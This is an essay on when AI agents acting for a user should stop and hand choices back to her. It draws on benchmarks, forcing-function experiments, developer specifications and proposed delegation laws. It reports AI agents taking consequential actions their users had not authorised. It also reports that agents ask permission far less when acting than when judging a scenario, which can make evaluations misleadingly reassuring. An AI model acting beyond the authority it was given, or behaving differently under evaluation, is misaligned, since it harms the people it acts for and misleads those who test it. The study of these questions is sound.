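| **Text the friend Ruth's train time** | Asks needlessly | Asks needlessly | Goes ahead |
| **Accept the neighbour's invitation** | May go ahead, because it looks like scheduling | Goes ahead | Asks |
| **Drop Ruth's weekly call with her father to free a slot** | May go ahead, for the same reason | Goes ahead | Asks, if it sees what the call means to him |
| **Renew the car insurance** | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | Asks needlessly, if she can't cancel the policy |

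Rules based on task type are easy to understand and check, but the same type of task can be trivial or serious. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a proposal about the legal position of people who use agents, partly addresses this problem. Its list of actions that should need extra confirmation includes irreversible transfers, legally binding submissions, and messages that materially affect third parties. To apply the last item, an agent has to consider how the message would affect them.

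One advantage of relying on Ruth's stated wishes is that she knows her own relationships. She can also give more detailed instructions than "ask me" or "don't ask me". Wheeler and colleagues argue that people may want to hand over the work without the authority. For example, Ruth could let the agent do all the research for a present but not choose one. She couldn't specify that with a single autonomy setting for the whole agent.

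Some evidence suggests that users think in these terms. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) found that students gave a general-purpose agent wide latitude with advice and low-stakes work, but wanted to confirm actions that were irreversible and visible to others. They regretted the agent acting without permission more than it getting something wrong. Stated wishes are limited, though, because people can state only what they foresee, and Ruth didn't think of the neighbour.

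A rule based on a task's features can cover cases nobody foresaw. *Intelligent AI Delegation* suggests two features. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, need stricter limits than actions that can, such as drafting one. Tasks whose success is a matter of preference need a person to specify what counts as good. Both features are useful, but neither measures moral weight. Ruth can return the scarf but can't get back a parking fee, even though the scarf matters more morally, and a logo's design is subjective but not a moral matter. An agent would also need to consider who has a claim on Ruth and whether that person would want her to do the thinking.

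### Can an agent tell when to ask?

Features are useful only if the agent recognises them. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten AI models on 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, messages, purchases, publishing and code. Each scenario included an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the same scenarios, and their majority view served as the reference answer.

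| Model | Acted when the students would not have | Held back when the students would have acted |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 54.8% | 19.4% |

Pochampally wrote 48 pairs of scenarios, each pair meant to differ in one feature, to see what the models were reacting to. In one pair, a user asks for a tidier downloads folder, and the agent either moves a file to the bin or deletes it for good. Models went ahead less often when the action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. When the user hadn't asked for the action, the drop was at least 78 points in every model. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference to most models.

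That last finding is the worrying one for Ruth, because whether others can see an action is about as close as the test comes to measuring whether the action represents her. But the finding rests on only 12 pairs from three kinds of situation, and none of the scenarios was designed to be morally difficult. The models tested are also older than GPT-6.2 Sol, so newer ones may do better.

A second problem, which may be harder to spot, is that every model paused to ask less often when it carried out the task itself than when it judged an action shown to it. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5% when judging to 4.2% when acting. A company that checks its agent by asking what it would do about a condolence letter could therefore get a reassuring answer from an agent that would send the letter without asking.

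Crude rules can also look better than they are. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a three-line rule that looked for risky words. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. An agent that stopped at words like "funeral" and "donate" might also score well, but without asking its user, it would tell the neighbour's landlord that he doesn't keep a dog.

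Models are much better at following rules than at guessing where the limits are. When Pochampally gave three models an explicit written policy, they applied it with balanced accuracy of 97% or more. So it is probably best for the agent to follow Ruth's own rules wherever she has made them and to judge other actions by their features. If the agent can't tell whether an action is weighty, it can hold the action and add the question to a short daily list, which is less disruptive than interrupting her.

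### Five ways to hand a choice back

Once the agent has decided to involve Ruth, it can do better than show her a finished proposal and a button.

| Form | What the agent does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons first** | Asks what she wants her friend to know before it shows any text | Takes effort when she has least to spare |
| **Unranked options** | Shows several presents in random order, along with a visit | The agent still wrote the list |
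| **Drafting from notes** | Turns her own rough lines into a letter | Smooth wording can replace what she meant |
| **Delay** | Holds a late-night reply until morning | Time can pass without any thinking |
| **Reviewing standing rules** | Asks once a year what a regular payment is for | She can easily skip it |

People build on whatever text they see first. Asking for reasons first and drafting from notes both address this. If Ruth has already typed "his terrible singing", the agent will have to build its letter from that. Leaving options unranked takes away the advantage of coming first, although even a random order puts something at the top. Including options that nobody sells matters more than the order.

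An agent following a standing rule needs to notice when a case falls outside what its user had in mind. *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls for "dynamic cognitive friction", meaning that an agent should stop and question a request that is technically safe but doubtful in context. Ruth's yearly present for her sister breaks no safety rule, but an agent that has read emails about a quarrel between them has good reason to check with Ruth before it sends an affectionate card.

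### What happens when people have to think first

A cognitive forcing function is a design feature that makes people think before they see or accept a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several with 199 people. They looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the main source of carbohydrates 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away, while others were given a forcing function, such as a wait before the suggestion appeared.

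When the AI was wrong, people with only an explanation chose the wrong ingredient it suggested 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing function. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People who had no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing functions made no difference compared with explanations.

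People were only slightly less satisfied with the system that used forcing functions. On a five-point scale, they rated it as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64) and were slightly less keen to use it often (3.62 compared with 3.78), though the second difference could be due to chance. A harder problem for designers is that the people who liked a system best tended to do worst when the AI was wrong.

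Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained an error. Before giving feedback, some had to pick out the plan's assumptions, some had to imagine a key step changing, some did both, and some did neither.

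People prompted to look for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was statistically clear only against people prompted to imagine changes, not against those given no prompt. When the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than having no prompt. The study therefore gives little reason to think that either prompt works better than none. Participants rated the two prompts together as most helpful, although the combination didn't produce the most accurate feedback.

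The closest test of asking Ruth for her reasons is *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), in which 398 people wrote a short essay about the four-day working week. One group had an ordinary chatbot. Another had an assistant that guided them but wrote text for them only after they had stated a position and given a reason for it.

Those who had to state a view first spent about 28 minutes on the essay instead of 23 and reported more effort. AI-written text made up 27% of their essays, compared with 47% for the group with the ordinary chatbot. They still used the assistant, sending it more than twice as many messages as the other group did. The groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were, how much they felt the essay was theirs, or how much the design disrupted their writing. Fewer than half of those who unlocked the writing feature used it.

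Su and colleagues gave another group the same delays regardless of what they wrote, to test whether the thinking mattered or only the wait. AI text made up about 25% of these essays, so a delay alone did just as well on that measure. But the delay did less to get people started. When the feature unlocked, 38 of the 60 people who received it had not yet written a position and a supporting reason, and 16 had written nothing. However, the researchers recruited this group separately, and 34 of its 94 members never got the feature, partly because of a software fault, so the comparison can't show whether asking for reasons is better than waiting.

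Some kinds of friction take much more effort than they are worth. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write passages of 50 to 80 words with six awkward versions of a chatbot. One made users write their own answer first, one replied only with questions, and one showed its response only while they held down four keys. All six made people feel more ownership of the text than an ordinary chatbot did, but they also took more work.

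They also took longer, on average, than writing the passage with no AI. For something as short as a condolence note, it may be best for the agent to give Ruth an empty page and help only if she gets stuck. People who wrote alone later recalled far more of what they had written, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.38 for those who used the ordinary chatbot. Remembering the note would help Ruth answer for it, since her friend may well mention something in it.

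Of the six designs, writing an answer first caused the least extra frustration. It also let people keep their own ideas. One participant typed in what they knew about space exploration and asked the chatbot to summarise it using "my words" with some added insight. Ruth could work the same way from her memories of her friend's father. But people got round rules that seemed pointless. One participant met a 20-word minimum for prompts by padding requests with strings of repeated letters.

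These experiments used essays, meals, office documents and judgments about psychiatric patients. Nobody has tested whether a forcing function leads someone to write a kinder letter or choose a present more thoughtfully. The evidence supports asking users for a sentence or two of their own before showing them a draft, mainly because this seems to take little effort, but it doesn't support making every message an exercise in critical thinking.

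### Scoring agents on how well they support agency

Designers need a way to measure whether an agent leaves choices with its user. *HumanAgencyBench* scores models on six behaviours, with 500 invented user messages for each. In the most relevant tests, a user asks the model to make an important life decision and says she will act on the answer. The model scores well if it leaves the decision with her.

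Anthropic's models averaged 59.5% on these tests, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, OpenAI's 26.1% and xAI's 17.8%. Scores also varied widely among models from the same company. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.8%, while its GPT-4.1 scored 3.5%. Models typically expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents Ruth could use now.

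A high score on one behaviour doesn't guarantee high scores on others. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at accepting a user's unusual values without steering her towards conventional ones, averaging 25.1%. Scores can also fall sharply between versions. Some Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for declining to act as a user's partner or close friend, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. A company that assumes a new version will behave like the one it tested could be badly wrong.

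The tests measure single replies to requests for advice, but Ruth's agent also sends things for her. *EEFA* (Pallikala and Hariprasad, 2026), a newer paper, does cover actions. It proposes rating agents on five dimensions, with 25% of the total score for preserving the user's autonomy. That dimension has four parts: staying within the task, seeking confirmation, letting the user intervene, and referring problems to the user when it should. Raters give each part 0, 1 or 2 points based on what the agent did, not what it said it would do.

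The framework has no scores for any model yet, and nobody has validated it. Its averaging also lets good record-keeping make up for a letter that Ruth never saw. An agent that never sought confirmation but was otherwise perfect would get 6 of the 8 points for autonomy, or 7.5 out of 10, and about 9.4 out of 10 overall. Buyers and regulators would do better to look at the parts separately.

### What developers tell their models

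Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to avoid fostering reliance that they wouldn't endorse on reflection. This leaves room for reliance they would endorse, such as that of someone who needs a working program but doesn't want to learn how to write one. In its late 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to stay within the scope of action the user has agreed to and to take care with side effects that are hard to reverse. It also asks them to support users' ties to other people and not to encourage emotional dependence. Both companies revise these documents often.

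On reflection, Ruth would surely endorse relying on the agent for her insurance, but she might be uncomfortable to realise that it had been writing to her friend for a year. Concern about this kind of reliance can conflict with respect for her decisions. If she tells the agent to write and send the condolence letter without showing her, respect for her decision is a reason to send it, and concern about reliance is a reason to ask a question first. An agent can honour both by asking once and then doing as she says.

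### What if Ruth would rather not be asked?

Many people will find this tiresome. Ruth is an adult, and if she wants an agent to choose her presents, it isn't obvious why a software company should make that harder. Sorting choices well partly answers this complaint, because the agent can then handle most of what she delegates without asking her. She can also set rules in advance. If she tells the agent to stop asking about neighbours, it should stop, and that rule is her own judgment.

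Ruth's preferences don't settle one limit on what the agent writes, because her friend never agreed to her settings. An agent can reasonably refuse to write "I keep thinking about your dad" when it doesn't know whether Ruth does, just as it might refuse to tell other lies for her. It could still send a plain message of sympathy.

Users may leave for an agent that asks less of them. The experiments provide some evidence against this, since people who had to state a view before getting AI text were about as satisfied as the rest. But they were paid participants who couldn't switch to a competitor. *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers using AI to come up with ideas, describes a participant who copied the AI's output word for word when there was no friction and rejected friction when it was added. The users who most need friction may therefore be the first to leave.

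Designers can reduce this risk by adding extra checks only for users who need them. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) similarly suggests giving everyone a structured first review of a privacy policy and requiring another only from people who haven't understood it. The agent can skip the extra checks if Ruth usually changes something in the letters she reviews, but if she has approved ten in a row within two seconds each, it could ask her what the next one should say.

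Training also pushes agents to be agreeable. Users tend to rate conversations highly even when they hand over too much, and participants in the 2021 experiment similarly liked worse-performing systems. A model trained on immediate ratings would probably learn not to hand anything back. A developer could instead ask Ruth a month later whether she was glad she had sent a message, since by then she would know how her friend had taken it. This would be slower and produce less data, but it would capture some of the regret that immediate ratings miss.

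The hardest objection is that somebody at a company has to decide which choices are "moral". In the benchmark *HumanAgencyBench*, for example, simulated users give reasons for wanting the model to decide, such as being under stress. A model still loses points for deciding, though a good friend would sometimes tell you to take the job. *HumanAgencyBench* itself says that some users may prefer low-scoring models and that developers shouldn't use the scores as targets.

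An agent can avoid much of this by separating advice from authority. It can tell Ruth that the second care home looks better for her father, explain why, and still let her decide whether to sign. Handing the choice back leaves the answer to her, but it still imposes a view about which questions deserve her time. Reasonable people disagree about that, so no single boundary between choices to hand back and choices to handle will suit the millions of people who use the same agent. The three students who labelled Pochampally's scenarios had similar backgrounds, yet in 70 of the 149 cases where a majority emerged, one of them disagreed with the other two.

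### Who should draw the line?

Users are the right people to decide which relationships the agent should stay out of, because they know things that nobody else does, such as which neighbour once sat up all night with their sick child. But most will never open the settings, and those who do can't foresee every case. If user control means a long settings menu, the developer's defaults will determine almost everything.

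Developers should supply the starting rules for when an agent must stop and ask its user, because they can see patterns across many users and test whether the agent really stops when it should. They should write the rules in words that users can understand, let users change them, and publish how often the agent breaks them. But developers shouldn't be the only judges of whether the rules are good enough, because they have reasons to let the agent ask too little. An agent that asks less feels smoother to use, and one that buys more may earn them more.

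Laws are too general to determine which of Ruth's friends deserves a letter in her own words, but they can ensure that she gets to decide. *Delegation Rights* proposes that users' permission should be explicit, specific to a task and easy to withdraw without closing the account. It also proposes logs of what the agent did, when, under what permission, and whether the action needed extra confirmation. With such a log, Ruth could find out in five minutes what her agent had said to whom. A rule that applied to every company would also prevent competitors from winning customers by no longer asking for their permission.

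The European Commission's proposed rules on confirming contracts would help users keep these choices, but they wouldn't cover a letter to a friend. Lawmakers could extend the idea to messages by requiring an agent to ask, when a user first connects it to her email, whether it may write to people in her name, and to whom. The developer would suggest an answer, but the user would decide.

### Ruth's week again

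Suppose that when Ruth connects her agent to her email, it asks which decisions she wants to keep for herself. She says it mustn't write to friends or family about illness, death or quarrels, and it should ask before promising more than an hour of her time. It can buy household things for less than $50 without telling her. This takes her perhaps five minutes, and the models' record with explicit rules suggests that the agent will mostly follow hers.

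On Monday the neighbour asks for help with his move. Under Ruth's rule, the agent can't say yes. It tells him that she will reply this evening, so he doesn't put off his cousin. Then it tells Ruth what he needs and that her calendar shows nothing for Saturday, and asks what she would like to do. She remembers that she was keeping the morning for her friend and offers him the afternoon. The agent can write the reply, because she has made the decision and the neighbour only needs to know when she is coming.

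When the friend's message arrives, the agent shows it to her with the date of the funeral but doesn't draft a reply. She writes four sentences and gets stuck. The agent asks what she remembers about the father, and she types something about cards and his terrible singing. It suggests how to fit that in, using her words. She finishes after midnight. The agent offers to hold the letter until morning, but she declines. It adds Saturday morning's visit to the calendar so nothing else can take the slot.

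For the donation, the agent asks what she wants her $1,000 to achieve before it names any charities. It then shows her several in random order, with the measure it used for each, and she decides what share each will get for the year. Next January, it will ask her what each payment is for before it shows her this year's answer. The default when she doesn't respond has to depend on what is at stake for the other person. If she ignores the question about the payments, they should continue, because people depend on them and she chose them with some care, but the agent shouldn't send a letter if she ignores a question about it.

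Two weeks before her sister's birthday, the agent asks Ruth what sort of year her sister has had. If Ruth writes that her sister has been worn out since changing jobs, the agent can list a scarf, a book and a weekend visit, in no particular order, and arrange the parcel or the train tickets once Ruth has chosen. If Ruth writes that she has no idea, the agent could suggest that she ring her sister and ask.
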